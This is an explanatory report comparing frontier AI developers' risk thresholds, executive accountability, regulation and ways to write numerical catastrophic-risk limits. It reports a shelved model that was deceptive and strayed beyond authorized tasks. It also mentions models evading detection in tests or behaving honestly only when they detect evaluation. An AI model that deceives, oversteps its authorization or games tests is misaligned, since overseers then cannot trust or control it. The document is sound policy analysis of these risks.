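The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computer systems. A model with "Critical" capability could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before it releases a model at the High level, and while it is still developing a model at the Critical level.

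These thresholds concern ability. The limit on risk is in the phrase "sufficiently minimize", for which OpenAI gives no probability. The company can therefore decide how much reduction is enough. OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is a milder form of Anthropic's collective-action argument, and OpenAI adopted it about ten months before Anthropic adopted its own.

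The thresholds affect what OpenAI releases. In August 2026, according to Axios, the company was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cyberattacks. Slowing a release for this reason is the cautious way to apply a threshold when tests are unreliable.

In September OpenAI went further and shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than it should have been and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,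 in November.

This is good evidence that a frontier AI developer will give up a planned product because of misalignment, even in a fierce race. It is weaker evidence for risk limits, because OpenAI compared the model's behaviour in tests with its own standards and did not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The decision also set OpenAI back by weeks rather than years. Nobody knows whether the same standards would hold if the next model failed too, or if a competitor were about to take the lead.

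### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case when a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level, and the company reviews it before releasing the model. Google DeepMind does not define "acceptable" with a number, so it decides how much risk to take only after its staff have developed a model and want to release it, which is the order that Koessler and colleagues warned against.

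Meta based its 2025 Frontier AI Framework on specific catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and on how much a model would contribute to each. If a model gave significant help but not enough to make the attack possible, Meta would not release it. If the model would uniquely enable the attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping hard to meet, because if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would uniquely enable it.

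In its 2025 framework, Microsoft rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each area it tracked. It could deploy a model if the risk was low or medium after it added safeguards. If it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate, it promised to pause development and deployment until it could. Many companies use a similar scale for ordinary business risks, but a "medium" risk of a late delivery is not comparable to a "medium" risk of a mass-casualty attack.

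### xAI's numbers

xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has two numerical limits. To be acceptable for deployment, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things such as biological weapons. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that first finds out what a model believes and then puts it under pressure to state something else.

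Of the six companies' limits, these two are the only ones that an outsider with the right test could show a model had breached. That is an advantage, but neither is a limit on risk.

Suppose a model answers 4% of restricted queries, which is within the limit. Someone who rephrases a request 20 times has a 56% chance of getting at least one answer, if each attempt is independent. If users send a million such requests in a year, the model answers 40,000 of them. The harm depends on who is asking, how useful the answers are and what other obstacles an attacker would face, none of which the limit measures. A model that answered 10% of queries, but only with material from school textbooks, would fail the test even though it might be safer than the model that answered 4%.

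The limit on dishonesty is a less direct measure of catastrophic risk. A model could lie in 49% of the benchmark's cases and still pass. Even a model that never lied on the benchmark might lie when it had more to gain, or might have been honest only because it detected the test. There is also nothing to link a score of one half, rather than one third or one tenth, to a particular chance of harm.

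A trading desk's value-at-risk limit is also a limit on a statistic, but the bank derives it from the loss it will accept in a crisis, so anyone who doubts the limit can check the calculation. xAI has no overall figure for the risk it will accept from which to derive its 1 in 20 limit.

| Company | Form of limit | Number | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely | None for risk | It delays if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close competitors are demonstrably safe and it is not. Otherwise it decides case by case. |
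| OpenAI | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk from High and Critical abilities | None | It does not release a High model. For a Critical model, it needs the safeguards during development. |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case that the risk is acceptable | None | It does not release the model until the case passes review. |
| Meta | The model's contribution to specific catastrophes | None | It does not release the model, or in the worst case stops developing it. |
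| Microsoft | A rating of medium or low after safeguards | None | It adds safeguards, or pauses if they are not enough. |
| xAI | Scores on two tests | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, under 1 in 2 dishonest | The model does not meet the criteria for deployment. |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

### The tolerance a company has anyway

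Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organizes itself to do so. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall was on criteria that no company met well.

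Almost no company set a quantitative risk tolerance. Most also did not name a model capability that would make them pause development, and did not search systematically for risks nobody had thought of.

The scores are for documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also reflect the researchers' view of good risk management. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which campaigns for AI companies to set numerical risk tolerances, so a framework built on qualitative arguments was bound to score badly. Anthropic's rewrite, which came after the study, would probably lose points for replacing its fixed commitments and gain some for its Risk Reports.

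The study's best argument, which does not depend on the scoring, is that a company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk the model carries, so it always operates with some risk tolerance, stated or not. A developer's leaders would presumably refuse to release a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a global catastrophe, but agree to release one with a 1 in 10 billion chance. Their tolerance is somewhere between the two, and if they have never discussed it, the chief executive and the head of safety may be working with figures a thousandfold apart without knowing it.

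A developer's board could state in one sentence, without a model, how much catastrophic risk the company accepts. The developer can object that it doesn't know the probability, so a written figure would only look precise. The Basel Committee abandoned banks' models of one-in-a-thousand-year losses for a related reason. But a company that goes ahead without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million has accepted that it may be 1 in 100.

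## Who answers for catastrophic risk at an AI company today?

When a developer releases a model, somebody at the company has decided to accept its risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer make that decision. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes it or chooses someone else to. At some other companies, outsiders can't tell who decides. The main laws on frontier AI penalize companies, and none lets a regulator fine or ban the person who made the decision.

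### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) creates the post of Responsible Scaling Officer and lists its duties. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, ensures that safety work has enough resources, and handles reports of rule-breaking. The list is similar to a UK senior manager's statement of responsibilities. But the officer also decides how to interpret the policy, including the parts that define the officer's own duties, whereas at a UK bank the regulator makes the final decision on whether a senior manager has done the job.

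The Responsible Scaling Officer's most important decision concerns Anthropic's regular Risk Report. Specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive then decide whether its assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after this decision. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. Both bodies have to approve the report in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, judges whether it does. An officer who wanted to avoid a vote would have a reason to describe the argument as minor.

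Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewer. Anthropic also hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether the company followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were good.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and most of the others get a version with few redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to see the full text, but Anthropic decided some of the material had become too sensitive. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

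Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including the ones the company could not substantiate. At Credit Suisse, warnings about Archegos reached a committee but not the board. A quarterly update might have come too late to save the bank, but its directors would at least have heard of Archegos.

Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over as Responsible Scaling Officer from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. The current policy does not name the officer, so it doesn't show whether Kaplan still has the job. By contrast, anyone can look up a UK bank's chief risk officer on a public register.

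Kaplan's appointment also shows how much the post differs from that of a chief risk officer, who is supposed to be independent of the business. As chief science officer, Kaplan helped lead the research that produced the models. He understood them better than an outsider would have, but he was also judging the safety of work he was partly responsible for.

Anthropic ran 133 million contractor exchanges without its bioweapon filters. If a bank had left a control switched off for eleven months, a regulator could have asked the responsible manager when they found out, what checks they had arranged and why those checks missed the problem. The same questions apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy. But only Anthropic's board and the trust are in a position to ask them, and the policy sets no fine, suspension or loss of pay for poor answers.

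### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a panel of the company's senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI's board works through its Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair in September 2024. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published when the company restructured in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. These terms give the committee some backing from a public official, while Anthropic's officer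 has nothing comparable.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In the chapter on who is responsible for managing risk, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The directors of the Irish company oversee the risks for EU purposes, but no individual is named.

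OpenAI's framework also lists who can propose changes to it, including the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. Many senior people therefore have a part in managing catastrophic risk, but the public version of the framework does not show which of them would have to explain a failure. Before 2016, British regulators had the same difficulty identifying who should answer for failures at banks.

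Some of the people responsible are publicly known anyway. Reuters identified Saachi Jain as OpenAI's safety chief in September 2026, when she explained why the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Her account was specific but voluntary. Unlike a UK senior manager, she had no legal duty to answer for the decision.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils. In 2025 its website named Shane Legg, a co-founder, as the leader of its AGI Safety Council, which deals with the most extreme risks. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president, chaired a second council that reviewed the company's research and products. The company's framework that year left approval of a model's safety case to the appropriate governance body. Outsiders could therefore name who led the discussion, but a council as a whole would have made the decision, which is the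 kind of arrangement the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained about.

Meta's 2025 framework had a leadership team decide whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. It did not list the team's members.

xAI came closer to the banking idea on paper. Its August 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", with one person responsible for each area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That avoids the gaps and overlaps that a bank's responsibilities map is meant to reveal. But xAI did not publish the owners' names or explain whether an owner could stop a release that Elon Musk, who runs the company, wanted to go ahead.

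The table compares the five companies with a UK bank. "Outside approval" means that a public body has to approve the person's appointment.

| | Public name | Written responsibilities | Outside approval | Personal sanction | Pay at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank | Yes, on a public register | Yes, filed with the regulators | Yes | Fine, suspension or ban | Yes, by regulation |
| Anthropic | Announced in 2024, missing from the current policy | Yes, for one officer | No | None in the policy | None in the policy |
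| OpenAI | Chief executive, safety chief and committee chair are known | For groups and companies, and for the chief executive's final decision | No | None in its frameworks | None in its frameworks |
| Google DeepMind | Council leaders | For councils | No | None in its framework | None in its framework |
| Meta | No | For an unnamed team | No | None in its framework | None in its framework |
| xAI | No | One owner for each area of risk | No | None in its framework | None in its framework |

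A company can dismiss an executive or withhold a bonus without having announced a policy on it. US stock exchange rules also require listed companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, to recover some executive pay if they have to correct their accounts. Under those rules, an executive who ignored evidence that a model was dangerous could still keep the whole bonus as long as the accounts were right.

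### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An accountable executive can act on a warning only if someone is willing to give it. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

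The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator of OpenAI's models. He replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

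Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who sends technical details outside, especially when hackers and foreign governments want them, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But an outside evaluator depends on staff telling it things the company might prefer to keep quiet. Without the messages and the investigation's findings, an outsider can't judge whether the punishment fitted the conduct.

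At a UK bank, a non-executive director is personally responsible for overseeing whistleblowing arrangements, and regulators could demand the documents in a similar dispute. Regulators fined Jes Staley for trying to identify a whistleblower, even though he did not silence anyone. OpenAI's researchers can go to court, but no AI regulator can examine how the company's leaders handled the case and penalize one of them.

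The dismissals may also affect employees who were never involved. Someone with doubts about a model will probably remember that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over contact with an evaluator, whatever the real reason for their dismissal. This makes it more important that staff know in advance whom they may speak to and what they may disclose.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes a summary of the risk assessment. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within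 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The framework must cover internal governance, meaning how the company ensures it carries out its own safety processes. The law does not require a company to put an executive in charge of this. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, including the chapter that names two companies.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the law is meant to let companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the expertise, while giving the government evidence to check their claims. This makes sense when nobody knows which rules would work. But it also means that a regulator can more easily object to a company breaking its own framework than to the framework being weak.

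Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under this law, and the company pays them, up to $1 million per violation. The same applies to the ban on misleading statements, so if a chief executive knowingly approved a false statement about catastrophic risk, the company that published it would pay the penalty.

The law protects employees who work on critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors at least every quarter. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee can safely report, so it is not clear that this provision would have protected a conversation like the one Korbak described,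 although other employment laws might.

New York came closer to requiring a named person. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required every large developer to write a safety protocol that designated senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislative leaders on amendments that replaced the protocol with a framework modelled on California's. The amendments also appear to have dropped the duty to designate senior personnel.

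Even the original wording would have been a modest step. It did not require the company to publish the person's name or a regulator to approve the appointment, and it set no penalty for doing the job badly. Its main benefit would have been to let an investigator find out within minutes whom to interview.

The amendments also cut the maximum fines, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act is stricter than California's on incident reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the act from January 2027. The department already requires a bank's most senior executive and its head of information security to sign a yearly statement on whether the bank complied with the department's cybersecurity rules, but the RAISE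 Act doesn't require a personal signature.

Ziosi adds that Illinois now has a similar framework, so three states have such laws. None of them has adopted anything like the SMCR.

### The European Union's code of practice

The strongest rules on who is responsible are European. In July 2025 the European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whose safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and following the code is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

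A developer that signs must decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, it defines measurable tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models have not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements to the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. A company can meet these requirements with capability thresholds alone, without stating a probability of harm.

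OpenAI responded with three tiers for cyberattacks, three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and three for loss of control. It has set none for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which it thinks may be better handled by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. A model reaches the second loss-of-control tier if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection across many kinds of test. OpenAI describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement, and expects they may change substantially.

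The code also divides responsibility for these risks into four jobs:

- The board, or a committee of the board, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that those activities create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This person may not also run research or products.
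- An internal auditor or someone in a similar post checks that the system works.

This is very close to how a bank organizes itself. The rule about the monitoring executive addresses the problem at Credit Suisse, where the unit that set Archegos's margin was part of the business. Under the same rule, a chief science officer could not fill the monitoring role, although Anthropic could give that role to someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer.

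A developer following the code therefore has to assign responsibility to particular members of its senior management, but it does not have to name them publicly. OpenAI's framework is only a summary of what it has to give EU officials, and the full version may be more specific. The code does not require officials to approve the appointments, and nobody can be fined personally for neglecting one of the four jobs.

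Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can also demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. The fines are far larger than those in American state laws, as the example of a company with $20 billion in annual revenue shows:

| Law | Maximum fine | For the example company |
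|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% or 0.015% of revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million |

The example company earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. A release that brings in customers a month earlier would easily cover a fine of that size, so the American penalties probably deter a company mainly through bad publicity. A European fine could matter to shareholders, but the company would still decide whether the executive responsible lost anything.

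### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in Washington. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord's name overstates its content.

The accord has four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should:

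1. monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
3. have an independent outsider assess the controls;
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all of this.

Senior executives signed the accord in person: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Their signatures may make the accord more embarrassing to ignore, but they did not make the signers personally responsible for anything in it; the duties belong to teams, committees, auditors and companies.

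The accord has no legal force either. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) includes "police yourselves" in its summary of the terms.

The commitments had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines that the White House and the companies agreed on December 3. By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. SpaceX is listed instead of xAI because it bought xAI in February 2026.

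The companies agreed to act by the deadline on the auditors and the internal teams, but the wording about the boards is weaker. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

These dates make the accord more useful, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether Meta has hired an auditor. But each company writes the standards its auditor is supposed to check, and it can meet the hiring deadline a month before finishing them. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor in December and still release its next model without a completed audit.

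### Proposals for federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for a law that would go further: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI systems from completely taking over their own development, and measures to control the overall pace of progress. None is about the responsibility of individual executives.

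Outside evaluators could make it easier to hold someone responsible. Amodei wants them to have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. A regulator investigating what an executive knew usually has to rely on the company's records and on staff whose jobs depend on the company. An evaluator with that access would be a third source, if the company could not remove evaluators whose findings it disliked.

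Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for stronger penalties on companies. It proposed giving the government authority to block dangerous models, and fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. That would bring American fines closer to European ones. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan also includes penalties for false statements and a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient. The White House accord has no such safeguard against lenient evaluators.

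In September, senators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist quoted in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The test sounds like the one for UK senior managers, but it would apply to the company. The company would also have to produce the evidence, much as bankers would have under the reversed burden of proof that Parliament passed in 2013 and abandoned before it took effect.

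One proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, would require every large developer to appoint a named officer responsible for maintaining its safety framework and putting it into practice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* takes a second idea from banking, that government examiners should inspect developers' safety practices continuously, as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest American banks. The examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough.

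ARI also wants to replace an informal system that it considers unpredictable. In August 2026, it wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, officials already have some control over what companies release, but an executive can't plan to meet an unwritten standard, and the public can't tell whether the executive or the official made a mistake. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to stop a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

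With a named officer, those examiners would know whom to question when a company departed from its framework. ARI's requirement leaves open whether the officer could refuse to approve a release. If the officer lacked that power, a company could give the job to a compliance manager with no say in the decision, and the chief executive could still claim that safety was somebody else's responsibility.

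## How could a limit on catastrophic AI risk be written, and who should set it?

An officer with the power to refuse a release would still need to know how much risk is too much. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have set such limits for decades, usually as a number. A frontier AI developer could do the same, but its staff would need a way to test whether a model was within the limit. Somebody also has to choose the number, and most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have no say in the developer's decisions.

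### Five forms of limit

| Form | Made-up example |
|---|---|
| Probability times severity | AI-assisted attacks may cause no more than 10 deaths a year on average. |
| Probability of a described scenario | The chance that a model helps somebody black out a large city must be below 1 in 1,000 per year. |
| Curve of frequency against deaths | Events that kill 50 people may happen once in 5,000 years, and events that kill 500 once in 50,000 years. |
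| Added risk | A new model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. |
| Capability ceiling | No model may help a novice complete more than two of the five stages of a simulated attack. |

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the first form in the long run. Because severity is often hard to quantify, they suggest that developers begin with the second. Their example is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Even as an illustration, this limit is lax, because a 10% chance every year amounts to a 65% chance over a decade. It is also vague, since "damage" could mean an hour without electricity or a month.

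A limit on average deaths treats ten deaths every year as equal to 10,000 deaths once in a thousand years. Many people would consider the second much worse, because it could overwhelm hospitals and governments. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators who limit deaths usually set a maximum likelihood for each of several death tolls. Regulators can draw these limits as a curve showing the maximum allowed frequency of events that kill at least a given number of people.

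A curve would also give a developer separate tolerances for an accident that kills 50 people and for human extinction. But if an event that kills 50 is allowed once in 5,000 years, and an event that kills ten times as many must be ten times rarer, the limit for extinction would be about 1 in 800 billion per year. Nobody could show that a developer had met or missed that limit.

Many of the risks that AI could increase existed before it. Criminals already attack hospitals' computers, for example. Koessler and colleagues therefore think it usually makes more sense to limit the risk that a model adds than the total risk. They would state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

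The developer must then choose what to compare the model with. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers use a world without the model, while others use their own previous model or their competitors' models. Comparing with a previous model is the most dangerous option, because the baseline rises with every release. If each of ten new models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, each increase looks small, but the final risk is 2.6 times the original. A fixed baseline, such as the estimated risk in a particular year, would prevent this.

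Limits on a model's capabilities are the easiest kind to test but the least directly tied to harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They want the risk figure to inform these decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. If estimated risk exceeded that figure, the company might, for instance, have to notify its board or run further tests.

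### The numbers other industries use

| Activity | Limit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely |
| UK nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The death of a member of the public |
| US nuclear power | 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other accident | Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person living within a mile |
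| US rocket launches | 1 in 10,000 per launch | Expected casualties among the public |
| UK industrial sites | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |

Koessler and colleagues give the aviation, British nuclear and rocket figures. The American nuclear goal comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy statement. If about 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, the goal allows a reactor to add an annual risk of about 1 in 2 million. The last row comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The number of deaths in that row happens to match the minimum in California's AI law.

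Between the two British nuclear figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A plant with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have to fit a cheap valve that halved it, but might not have to spend £1 billion to remove the last tenth. Critics call the rule vague and say it can discourage innovation, but under it operators cannot stop improving safety as soon as their risk is just below the maximum.

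Aviation regulators based their limit on the accident record. Airliners were having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators therefore limited new designs to one such accident per 10 million flight-hours from all system failures combined. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight-hours.

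As Campos and colleagues calculate, a single plane would have to fly for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so engineers can't check the limit by waiting for crashes. They test the parts and combine the results. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is wrong if one event can disable both. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in flight and disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems.

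These limits work because engineers can test most parts thousands of times, and because a regulator can refuse to certify a design if the calculation is poor. They also cover accidental failures, such as a broken hydraulic pipe. But a person who wants to misuse an AI model will keep trying until something works, and may find one trick that defeats several safeguards at once.

A developer could not simply copy another industry's limit, because those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances was at the lenient end, and Switzerland's limit for fixed installations and tunnels was at the strict end. A limit for a single site also has to be much stricter than a limit for the whole world, because a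 country may have hundreds of sites.

### From a yearly limit to a test score

In a hypothetical example, a government decides that AI may add no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, equivalent to an average of 10 additional deaths a year. Five developers have equal shares of the market, so each may add up to 1 in 5,000.

A risk model connects this share to the AI model's abilities. Suppose that 1,000 people in the world want to carry out such an attack and that one in ten tries each year. That makes 100 attempts a year, 20 with each developer's model. The attack has five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the organism, and an attacker without AI has a 10% chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds.

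With 20 attempts and a share of 1 in 5,000, the developer's model may add at most 1 in 100,000 to each attempt's chance of success, which would double that chance to 2 in 100,000. If the model helps equally at all five stages, the capability threshold is a success rate of about 11.5% at each stage, up from 10%, because 1.15 to the fifth power is about 2.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that could measure how much a model helps an attacker. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the researchers compare their success rates. But the developer would need nearly 7,000 people in each group to tell a success rate of 11.5% from one of 10% reliably, so a clearly defined limit can still be too fine for any affordable test. If all the model's help came at one stage, the threshold for that stage would be 20%, and about 200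 people in each group would be enough.

Campos and colleagues add safeguards to the calculation. They distinguish a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a dangerous task, from a control indicator, such as the share of attackers that safeguards stop. Given any two of the risk tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator, the risk model determines the third. A developer that has fixed its risk tolerance and knows its model's score can therefore calculate the minimum performance its safeguards must reach.

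Suppose tests show that novices with the model succeed 20% of the time at every stage, twice the rate without it. Doubling the rate at five stages makes an attack 32 times as likely to succeed, so the model adds 31 times as much risk as the developer is allowed. Its safeguards must therefore stop about 97% of attackers from getting any help. If the best available safeguards stop only 90%, the success rate at each stage must stay below about 16%. Otherwise, the framework requires the developer to pause development until the safeguards improve.

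Everything so far depends on the 100 attempts a year, which is a guess. The thresholds change a great deal if it is wrong by a factor of ten, even though the government's limit stays the same:

| Attempts per year, worldwide | How much a model may multiply an attacker's chance | Highest success rate at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 times | 16.2% |
| 100 | 2 times | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 times | 10.2% |

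If developers set the threshold at 11.5% but there are actually 1,000 attempts, AI adds 1 in 100 to the yearly chance of an attack. That is ten times the limit, even though every model passes its test. If three of the inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the highest possible estimate would be a million times the lowest. Errors in different directions would often partly cancel out, but not reliably.

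Dividing the limit among developers is also a problem because attackers can choose their model. If all 100 attempts moved to one developer's model, that developer would use up the entire national or global allowance without changing anything. The total added risk would still be within the limit if every available model met the 11.5% threshold. But if attackers all used a sixth model that raised the success rate to 20% at each stage, the added risk would be 31 times the limit, however careful the other five developers had been.

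Even a rough model shows where better information would help most. Here, before paying for another large trial with novices, it would be worth finding out how many people try to make biological weapons. Neither companies nor governments can make a good estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know most about what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence about people who might misuse them.

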